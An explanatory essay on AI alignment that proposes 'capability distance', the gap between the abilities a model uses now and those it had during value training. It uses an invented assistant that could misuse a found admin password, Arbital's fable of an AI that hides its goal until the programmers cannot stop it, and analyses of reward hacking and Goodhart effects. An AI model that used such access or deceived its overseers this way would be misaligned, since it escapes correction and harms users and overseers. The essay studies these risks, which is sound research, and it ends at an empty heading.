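# Capability level as a measure of how far an input lies from a model's value training

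## How language models acquire abilities and values, and what distance from training means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Developers train a model to perform tasks, such as translating or writing code, and also to conduct itself in certain ways, such as refusing some requests, telling the truth, and leaving a user's files alone unless the user says otherwise. Training in conduct can cover only a sample of the situations the model will meet. Much of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, concerns what a model does outside that sample. A situation usually counts as outside the sample because the request is unusual, with an odd topic, a strange format, or a language that was rare in the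 training data. But a situation can also be outside the sample because the model has changed, since it may handle an ordinary request with abilities that it lacked, or seldom used, when its developers trained its values.

### From raw text to assistant

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training its Olmo models, which makes the usual order of training easy to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the network processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and program code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Nobody marks which passages are true or decent. The network learns grammar, facts, programming, and how people argue, flatter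 and threaten, because all of these help it predict text. Two shorter stages complete this base model, first "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then training on long documents.

A base model continues a text well but answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction x and a good response y. This training minimises −log π(y | x), averaged over all the pairs, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x (*Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025). The model learns by imitation, becoming more likely to produce the demonstrated response, but the data contain no information about what would have been wrong with a different one.

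Preference optimisation adds a comparison between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained to predict their rankings. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty term keeps the model close to its starting copy, since it could otherwise drift far from that copy as training raises its score. Direct preference optimisation, the method used in Olmo 3, doesn't need a reward model. For each prompt, it takes one preferred and one rejected response and raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting copy.

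In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks, so people don't need to rank them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Olmo 3's training ends with this stage, though the data also includes general chat, which a program can't check.

For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family, base training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. After the release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days and obtained a stronger model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The model's abilities were still growing weeks after its preference training had ended.

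### Which stages shape what

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and most deliberate shaping of conduct happens in post-training, but post-training also improves abilities. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call supervised fine-tuning "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up" in *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon. They fine-tune a public base model on nine million examples of chat, science, mathematics, coding and tool use, then run seven reinforcement learning stages in a row. The coding stage raised the score on one programming benchmark from 68.6 to 75.9. RLHF comes last because its reward, a judge's opinion of open-ended answers, is the easiest to game. It raised the win rate in a creative-writing comparison from 38.6 to 53.0.

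The reinforcement learning in *Rufus-Air* concentrates on tasks with a middling pass rate (the share of repeated attempts that succeed). Chang and colleagues drop the prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, those that it never solves. A model trained this way therefore practices near the limit of its current ability, and that limit moves during training. Every later stage updates the same parameters as the earlier ones, and Chang and colleagues say that their ordering of the stages does not protect earlier gains. Their model scored 67.8 on a benchmark of real software repairs after the stage for coding agents and 65.6 at the end of the pipeline. A drop that small may be noise, but nothing in the method would prevent a larger one, whether in skills or in conduct.

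The companies that sell the most capable models publish less about their methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training "aimed at making it an assistant whose behavior aligns with the values" in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that behaviour may not always match the document. According to the system card, outside testers may receive versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. So a developer can leave out much of the training in conduct and still have a working model to test. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the most important post-training stage and that standard preference optimisation changes little afterwards, though they did not examine the values already acquired in pretraining.

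Developers also mix and repeat the training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes the frontier pipeline as a loop. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a return to fine-tuning to close performance gaps found after reinforcement learning. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve specialist models, each trained for one domain, as teachers for a single final model. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), one reinforcement learning stage combines reward models, automatic checkers and signals of task success.

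Value training has to mean the stages intended to shape how a model behaves and what it prefers, rather than what it can do, wherever those stages fall in the sequence. Olmo 3 has an identifiable preference stage, and the checkpoint that went into it is also identifiable. With *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the same updates train both values and abilities, so "how able the model was during value training" refers to a range of ability rather than a single level.

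### Values as tendencies

Here, a model's values are stable tendencies in what it chooses when it could choose otherwise. The term need not imply anything about feelings or convictions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. It sorts 28 propensities into five clusters, one of which is values.

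The last clause of that definition matters because a model that cannot break into a bank's computers does not show respect for property by staying out of them. Its conduct becomes evidence about its values only once it could break in.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For an ability they use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

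P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A tendency works differently, because there can be too much of it as well as too little. Each task therefore gets a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success becomes proportional to

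σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

a hill whose top lies midway between the limits. The symbol θ now stands for the strength of the tendency, for instance how averse the model is to risk.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference does. The researchers deliberately wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency and not a lack of skill. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the method reveals tendencies only on tasks that are easy for the model.

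Stability is also a matter of degree, and a tendency measured in one setting may not be equally strong in another. For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, Matt Kearney and colleagues sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had set a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and twenty languages. After they controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, Claude still leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who submit the same business plan in different languages may therefore get different impressions of its quality. Beyond tone, Claude leaned towards honesty and transparency in Dutch, where it more readily admitted its own errors, and towards a focus on results in Indonesian.

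### How far from training

The training distribution is the range of inputs a model receives in training and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between those inputs and the ones the model receives later. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that whether a network handles an input well depends on how far outside the training distribution the input lies, and in what ways. Researchers often classify inputs only as inside or outside the distribution.

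The essay uses the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. Suppose the training pictures show metal forks with three or five tines from various angles. A familiar fork seen from an angle missing from the training pictures is hardly new. A four-tined fork is new but falls between the training examples. A two-tined fork falls outside them in one respect, and the network may well get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is far outside them in several respects at once. The essay likens training a chatbot and then trusting it to run the world to this last case.

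For a language model, the corresponding quantity is input distance, which is how much a request differs from the training requests in wording, format, subject or setting. This is separate from difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in its prompt. Each contained an expression with exactly two unknown quantities, whose values the model had to request before computing the result. Gopher handled expressions with one and three unknowns, but it went wrong on the easiest problem in the set, 6 + 2, which has none. It responded "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer, 8, after the user replied.

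### Being unable and choosing wrongly

When an input is far from a model's training, the model may lose the ability to handle it, or it may keep the ability but use it wrongly. These failures have different remedies, so it matters which one has occurred. The language model Gopher failed in the second way. It could add, but it had learned to ask a question first and kept doing so when the question was no longer needed.

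Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent. It moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it doesn't initially know. During training, an expert bot visits them correctly, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is an ability failure. They then restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered skilfully round the obstacles, but it followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe the penalties. This is a value failure, usually called goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, following the bot had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

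The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the model be capable of the intended behaviour in the new setting but do something else. Provisionally, a model is capable of a behaviour if a little prompting or a small amount of further training would bring it out. By that standard, we can't infer anything about the upside-down agent's goals from its failure. That kind of failure also does less harm, since an agent that flounders scores about zero, while the one that followed the wrong bot scored far below zero. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations, concludes more generally that an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), measures that normally improve generalisation, such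 as giving an agent a more accurate model of its surroundings, may be useless or harmful when the agent has learned the wrong goal.

Abilities and values are harder to separate outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that pursuing a wrong goal often makes a system bad at its job as well, so it looks incompetent and its developers are unlikely to release it. This is somewhat reassuring for crude cases, but less so for cases where a system with a wrong goal performs well for as long as anyone is checking.

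Somebody changed the network's input in the fork and bot examples, but not in another experiment by Shah and colleagues. An agent in a small grid world earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, it felled every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. The rules stayed the same throughout, but the agent's own skill had brought it into a situation that its earlier experience did not cover.

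In that example the input did eventually change, because a grid without trees looks different from one with trees. In the next case, the input doesn't change at all. During value training, a user asks a model to cut the running costs of a website, and the model can only write a page of advice. Two years later, another user types the same words to a successor that can log in to the accounts, cancel contracts and delete the backups. The input distance is zero by any measure of wording, format or subject. Has the distance from training changed if the request is the same but the model is more capable?

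## When a familiar request counts as far from training

The distance has changed in one respect, because the earlier model had no login to the website's accounts, so nobody ever graded how it behaved with one. This kind of novelty has no established name. "Capability distance" is shorthand for how far the abilities a model uses on an input exceed those it had, or regularly used, during value training.

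Capability distance depends on a model's history as well as on the input. Suppose two equally skilled assistants, both with a login, receive the website request. The first practised on real accounts throughout its value training, and graders checked what it cancelled. The second only wrote advice during value training and got its login afterwards. The request is close to the first assistant's training but far from the second's.

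To put a number on it, take an ability that a model uses on some input. Let r be the share of the model's present runs on that input that use the ability. Let r₀ be the share of graded episodes that used it, where a graded episode is one attempt at a similar task that value training then rewarded or penalised. The distance for that ability is

d = log₁₀(r / r₀),

or zero if the ability has become rarer. An ability that turns up a hundred times as often as it did in value training has a distance of 2. If a model uses several abilities on an input, the largest d counts. Value training need not have happened at a single level of ability for this to work, because each episode enters the count with whatever skill the model had at the time.

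### Absent abilities and unused ones

The formula breaks down when r₀ is zero, and it then matters whether the model could not do the task or could but never did. According to Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", which means only that aiming at the task best explains its output. They compare this to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and still has that ability when he fails in a badly lit room. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

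In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set numerical thresholds for when a model lacks an ability and when it has it reliably. They use the rule of three, by which zero successes in n attempts put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a problem, its true success rate is probably below 2.3%, and they count the ability as absent. They count it as reliable if the success rate is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight attempts. These thresholds reflect only a budget of attempts, so a company that runs a model a million times will see successes that 128 attempts would miss.

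If the model lacked an ability during value training, developers could not grade how it used that ability. They could still have asked the model what it would do with the ability, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that answers to short descriptions of a situation are unlikely to represent what an agent does in it. In that case, the request's distance from training depends on how much harder the task is than anything the model could do at the time, and measuring this requires a scale of difficulty. If the model had the ability but seldom used it, developers could have prompted the model to use it and graded the results. That gap is easier to close, provided someone suspects it exists.

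### The locked data source

The rarely used kind can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. An assistant has to deliver a sales report by noon, but the database with the figures is locked. Value training includes 5,000 episodes of this task. In nearly all of them, the assistant finds no way around the lock, says so, and sends what it has. The graders approve of this. In five episodes (0.1%), it finds an administrator's password in an old script and has to decide whether to use it.

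So the assistant could choose whether to use the password in only five graded episodes. The other 4,995 rewarded it for stopping when it had no way to continue. Stopping in those episodes is equally consistent with respect for the lock and a tendency to get the data by any available route. A later model searches files better and finds the password in 40% of its runs on the same request. The ratio r/r₀ is 0.4/0.001 = 400, and d is about 2.6.

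Suppose the assistant left the password alone in all five episodes. An evaluator who counts 5,000 clean episodes will apply the rule of three and conclude that misuse occurs in at most 0.06% of runs. This is correct for the earlier model. But only five of those episodes show what the model does after finding the password, and the exact 95% upper limit on misuse for five clean cases is 45%, the p that solves (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05. If the later model, which finds the password in 40% of its runs, makes the choice as the earlier one did, misuse could still occur in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of its runs, 300 times the evaluator's limit. The later model may well behave perfectly, but five cases are too few to establish that.

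The number of graded choices matters as well as the ratio. If value training had included five million episodes, the same 0.1% would have supplied 5,000 graded choices. The distance would still be 2.6, but the developers would know a lot about what the earlier model did with a password. A report of a capability distance should therefore include the number of graded choices.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training: a deployed model may process far more inputs, and a shift between training and deployment may make rare events more likely. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues address the first reason. They estimate the probability that each query produces some unwanted behaviour, find that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with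 the number of queries, and make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested. In the locked-data case, the earlier model would encounter the password 1,000 times in a million runs, while the later model would encounter it as many times in 2,500 runs. A forecast that extrapolates from the earlier model to more queries would miss this increase because the rate per run has changed.

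### Combining the two distances

Input distance and capability distance can vary independently:

| | Small capability distance | Large capability distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Small input distance** | The earlier assistant gets another request for the sales report and finds the database locked. | The later model gets the same request and finds the password in 40% of runs. |
| **Large input distance** | A user asks in Faroese for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill. The model already wrote good Faroese during value training but saw no Faroese requests there. | An agent runs the machines of an unfamiliar factory and finds a flaw in their control software that it could not have found before. |

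A test suite of odd topics and rare languages covers the bottom row. It would miss the later model with the password, because that model's request is ordinary.

The Faroese case is harder to classify if the model learned the language after value training. The request then relies on a new ability, so its capability distance is large by definition. But the model has often had to decide in other languages how politely to write to a debtor, so the values it needs are familiar. The case would be different if learning Faroese let the model read a hacker's instructions, because the language would then give it something new to do.

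Mathematics is a clearer example of how a task can be new without being dangerous. Suppose a model could write two-page proofs during value training and now writes forty-page ones. Its capability distance is large, but if a program checks every line, the task involves no moral choice and the distance is no cause for concern. If people have to rely on the model's claim that the proof is correct, the model does face a moral choice about whether to admit a gap that no reader is likely to find.

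Abilities can also come from outside the network. Effective capability is what a model can do with its weights (its trained parameters), reasoning time, tools and surrounding software. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps). It estimated how much extra training compute would have produced each improvement. Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists scaffolds that let a model break a task into subgoals and delegate them to copies of itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum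 and Young cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised success at Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

Whether a model with added scaffolding is still the same model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the core function that maps text to scores for the next token, and they treat scaffolding as a background condition. They allow that a very complex scaffold amounts to a new model. Capability distance doesn't depend on the answer, because it compares what the whole system did in value training with what the whole system does now. The distance can therefore grow suddenly, with no change to the weights, when someone connects a browser or allows an hour of reasoning instead of a minute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use "Training-Scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that good conduct learned in training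 survives such additions. They point out that outsiders build most scaffolds, so a developer can't train against all of them.

The definition also covers an ability that the model already had but never showed. Suppose the earlier assistant could have found the password in 40% of runs, but during value training it was instructed to stop at the first failed login. Once that instruction is removed, the request still counts as far from training, even though the assistant is no more capable than before, because graders couldn't correct conduct that never occurred during training.

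### Can anyone count abilities?

Finding a way past the lock might count as one ability or as several, such as listing files, recognising a password and working out which account it opens. This choice affects how far the request counts as being from training. Wang and colleagues consider a task of five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success. Every step passes their threshold for a reliable ability, but the whole task succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.24%, and counts as absent. If training raises each step to 70%, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, about 17%, and counts as reliable. The model can then do a task it almost never completed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

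Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out latent ones, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it creates them. The dispute matters little for capability distance, which depends on how often a graded episode got as far as the choice. The useful unit is therefore the whole chain that leads to the password, however many skills it contains.

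This measure of distance is still imprecise. Harding and Sharadin stress that any claim about a capability depends on which test cases the evaluator picks and what counts as success, so two evaluators can arrive at different distances for the same model. Using a general capability score doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that training for the highest average reward can sacrifice particular skills, so a model that is stronger overall may be weaker at the skill in question.

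A broader objection is that everything is new under some description. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make a version of this precise in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They say that a network interpolates if a new example lies within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. They argue that this almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. By that standard, practically every picture a network classifies is outside its training, including the many it classifies correctly, so they doubt that the standard is a good guide to generalisation.

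Novelty alone is therefore no reason to expect trouble. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about further draws from it, but none about a different barrel. Electrons before and after January 1, 2017 could also count as two barrels, yet nobody expects their mass to differ. The entry concludes that distrust needs a substantive reason. Its reason for distrusting a model that behaved well while it was weak is that greater intelligence or new material resources let the model consider policies it previously could not. The locked-data case has a reason of this kind, because the new skill leads to a choice that value training hardly covered. The forty-page proof has no such reason, so the objection succeeds in that case.

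### Is this ordinary distribution shift?

The most serious objection is that capability distance is just a new name for distribution shift, and that a password-locked model is another example of it.

The best reply separates prompts from trajectories. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning steps and actions that a model produces in response to an input. In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, a prompt x comes from a task distribution q. At each turn t, the model's policy π chooses an action aₜ in light of everything so far, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. If sₜ is the history up to turn t, the probability of a trajectory is

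q(x) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · Env(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

In the locked-data case, q is the same for both models, and so is the environment, which still has the password in an old script. Only π has changed, and this makes trajectories containing the password 400 times as common. A developer who compares the prompts from the two periods will find no shift.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) described this effect in programs that learn to copy an expert, for instance at steering a car in a video game. The learner's own actions determine what it sees next, which violates the usual assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert meets can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes,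 compared with an average of 0.5 if the errors were independent. These learners reach unfamiliar situations by making mistakes, but the model with the password reaches them by succeeding, so better performance takes it further from its training.

Even if the reply is right, the locked-data case is a distribution shift when measured over trajectories. Whether it is one by other measures depends on the definition, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions vary. Some compare trajectories, and others compare how often an agent visits each state. The paper's own taxonomy requires a change in one of five components, such as the environment's dynamics or the reward, and ordinary improvement of the policy does not automatically count. The input also looks unfamiliar once the password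 is on the screen, because the model's context then contains text that almost never appeared in value training. A measure applied at that moment could detect this.

Remedies for distribution shift should therefore help. Ross and colleagues had an expert label the situations that the learner reached, and Li and colleagues adapted the method to software agents. For the smaller of their two models, the adapted method raised the share of problems solved by 3.9 percentage points over the best alternative. That is a gain in skill, and conduct may respond differently. The equivalent for values would be to have the new model attempt the old tasks and to grade what it does.

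OpenAI already does something similar when it tests a model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an earlier model, keep everything up to a user's message, and let the new model write the next response. Prompts seem to stay much the same between releases. When the researchers replaced conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with ones from the GPT-5.4 period, the estimated rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 changed by at most a factor of about 2.5. A model can still behave in new ways on familiar prompts. GPT-5.1 began to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the researchers found that their method would have caught this before release. They don't trace the behaviour to greater ability, so it is not yet an example of capability distance.

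The method is weakest where capability distance is largest. For agents, a second model has to simulate tool responses, partly by consulting the original run. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. They also warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to step-changes in capability.

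## How a wider choice of actions changes what the same values select

A step-change in capability can change what a model does even if its values stay the same. A model's choices depend on its preferences and on its option set, the actions and plans it can both think of and carry out in a given situation. In the locked-data case, finding the password adds an option, and preferences that seldom mattered there now determine what the model does. A model can gain an option by thinking of a new plan or by getting a tool for a plan it could already describe.

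### The smile fable

Arbital illustrates its idea of a "context disaster" with a deliberately oversimplified fable. Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by doing its assigned tasks well. Once it controls a few simple robots, it discovers that tickling people also works, and the programmers reprogram it to stop the tickling. The AI then reads Wikipedia and realises that heroin would produce a great deal of what its goal defines as "happiness". By now it can also predict that the programmers would edit its goal again if it tried to give people heroin, so it doesn't try, and it behaves as reassuringly as it can. Eventually it converts every galaxy within reach into tiny computers that implement whatever version of "happiness" takes the fewest resources.

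Arbital sorts such failures into three classes. In one, "more options, more problems", a goal that leads to a good action when there are few options leads to a bad one when there are more, as when the robots made tickling possible. Patching helps less than it seems to, because the programmers blocked tickling but left the drive for smiles in place, and that drive could still produce similar behaviour.

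In a "treacherous turn", a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI knows that its preferences differ from the programmers' and deliberately behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. The fable reaches this stage with the heroin.

"Revving into the red" covers cases in which thinking harder makes part of the system behave strangely. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that treats simpler explanations of the universe as more probable. It acts sensibly while it considers only ordinary explanations. Once it is clever enough to consider exotic ones, in which its actions affect unimaginably large numbers of beings, these start to dominate its decisions even though it gives them tiny probabilities. The AI in this example has an explicit rule for weighing hypotheses and an unbounded goal, so the example applies less readily to language models than the other two classes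 do.

### The narrow and the wide policy space

The first two classes differ by a single sign in Arbital's notation, slightly simplified here. V is the value of an outcome by human standards, with zero set at never running the AI, and U is the AI's own goal. A policy π is a complete plan of action. The AI can devise and carry out the policies in a narrow set Π₁ at an early time, and those in a wider set Π₂ later. Each time, it chooses the policy with the highest expected U that it has worked out how to achieve, which is π₁ at the early time and π₂ later.

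Write P₁(V | π) for the value that the AI itself expects from policy π at the early time, P₂(V | π) for what it expects at the later time, and Q₁(V | π) for what the programmers expect at the early time. "More options, more problems" is then the case where

Q₁(V | π₁) > 0, P₁(V | π₁) > 0, and P₂(V | π₂) < 0.

The programmers and the AI both expect the early policy to turn out well for people, and both may be right. The goal U is the same throughout, but its best policy in Π₂ is bad for people. In a treacherous turn, the middle term changes sign:

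Q₁(V | π₁) > 0, P₁(V | π₁) < 0, and P₂(V | π₂) < 0.

Here the AI already knows at the early time that its policy will end badly by human standards, and the programmers don't.

The philosopher John Danaher has raised a "safety test objection" to stories of AI catastrophe, which is that developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. This can work if the problem is only a missing option, because testers can supply the option. For example, they can plant a password in a mock database and see whether the assistant uses it, although a model that recognises the test may behave differently in it. Good conduct in tests is very weak evidence against a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Arbital quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's analogy of a deal, due on Wednesday, in which the other party will either hand over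 a billion dollars or steal ten billion. Asking that person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over. Danaher worried that on this view no evidence could ever count in an AI's favour. Yudkowsky replied that the evidence has to come from something other than short-term behaviour, such as records of the AI's thinking that would capture its first intention to hide something.

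The notation is a strong idealisation, in which the AI has one consistent goal and always takes the best policy it can find. A language model's values are tendencies that vary with the language and the task. The notation also describes how things could go wrong without giving a reason to think they will. They go wrong only if the best policy in the wider set is worse for people than the best policy in the narrow one, and a larger choice usually helps whoever is choosing.

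### Do more options make outcomes worse?

The usual argument that a wider choice of actions changes what the same values select is based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an agent ranks its options by a proxy score U, which equals the true value V plus an error X. Picking the highest score favours options with a high true value, but also options with a large positive error. Arbital calls this Goodhart's Curse and says it gets worse as the number of options grows.

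Suppose, for example, that V and X are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of any score is then true value. If m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the highest-scoring of n options has an expected true value of m/√2. This is about 1.09 for 10 options (m ≈ 1.54) and about 2.72 for 10,000 options (m ≈ 3.85).

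The expected error of the chosen option also grows from 1.09 to 2.72, so the curse is real. An agent that could see V directly would have achieved 3.85 with the larger set, so the loss from using an imperfect score has grown from 0.45 to 1.13. Even so, the people affected are much better off than with 10 options. If the error is made larger, the true value rises more slowly, but it still rises.

The shape of the error can change this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but still much more common than under a bell curve, as with financial returns. The table compares normal error with heavy-tailed error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both errors have a variance of 3, and the true value is standard normal in every column.

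| Number of options | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 3 | Heavy-tailed error, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.93 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

With 10 options, the heavy-tailed error does no more damage than a normal one of the same variance. With 10,000 options, the winner almost always scores highest because of one rare, very large error, and its true value is close to that of an option picked at random. Tests on the small set would not have revealed this.

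### Heavy tails and what they do to RLHF

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In their setup, the agent accepts only options that score above a rising threshold, and the error is independent of the true value. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value falls back to the average. They call this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

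Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with the penalty in RLHF that keeps a model close to its starting copy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the new model and the starting copy, respectively, give an output. Developers hope that a model with a small divergence will produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores for the starting copy's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

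Suppose the starting copy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy is the same except that 0.1% of its outputs score above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to its average score, but the divergence is only about 0.02. If high scores were as rare as e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10. So with heavy tails a model can get a large reward by exploiting an error once in a thousand outputs, while the other 999 are no better than before. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find them.

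They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger of which has seven billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were approximately normal. The results on random strings of tokens were less clear. The researchers then used an attack algorithm to search for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for a divergence of over 13. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although both are small by current standards and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

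This does not explain why experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023 found that true performance falls when a model optimises a learned reward for too long. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other, and even a mild dependence can be enough to cause the fall. In their example, the score is unbiased at every level of true value and the error is light-tailed, but errors occur only for options of middling value. The highest scores then go to middling options with large positive errors, so strong selection yields a true value of zero.

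A cap on the score would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal in another way. A trading agent whose rewards are limited in size can get the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no incentive to avoid the ruinous one.

### One terrible option

Catastrophic Goodhart is a milder result than its name suggests, because the outcome is no worse than with no optimisation. The outcome in Arbital's fable is far worse than that, which requires an option that scores well for the same reason it does harm. For example, if a user asks an agent to cut a website's running costs, deleting the backups does cut them, so that option ranks highly on a score that measures only money.

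A single option with a high score and a terrible true value can make the wider choice worse than the narrow one. In the earlier example with normal errors of variance 1 and 10,000 options, the best score averages about 5.4. If we add an option with a score of 10 and a true value of −100, the agent will almost certainly take it. If the wider set contains such an option with probability p, the expected true value of the agent's choice is roughly 2.72(1 − p) − 100p, which falls below the narrow set's 1.09 once p exceeds about 1.6%. If the terrible option has a true value of −10,000, the threshold is about 0.016%.

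More options therefore make things worse only when new abilities open up actions that the model's values rate highly and people would regard as disastrous. Both parts of this condition are open to dispute. New abilities also bring better legitimate actions. An assistant that can search old scripts for passwords can probably also work out who runs the database and ask for access. And if the model's values cover permission as well as the report, using the password will score low however many options the model has. The argument is strongest where training rewarded only the result, and where a single action can do great and lasting damage. This mechanism alone is not enough for Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", a predicted stage at which abilities generalise widely and alignment does not.

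### Simulated traffic and learned cheating

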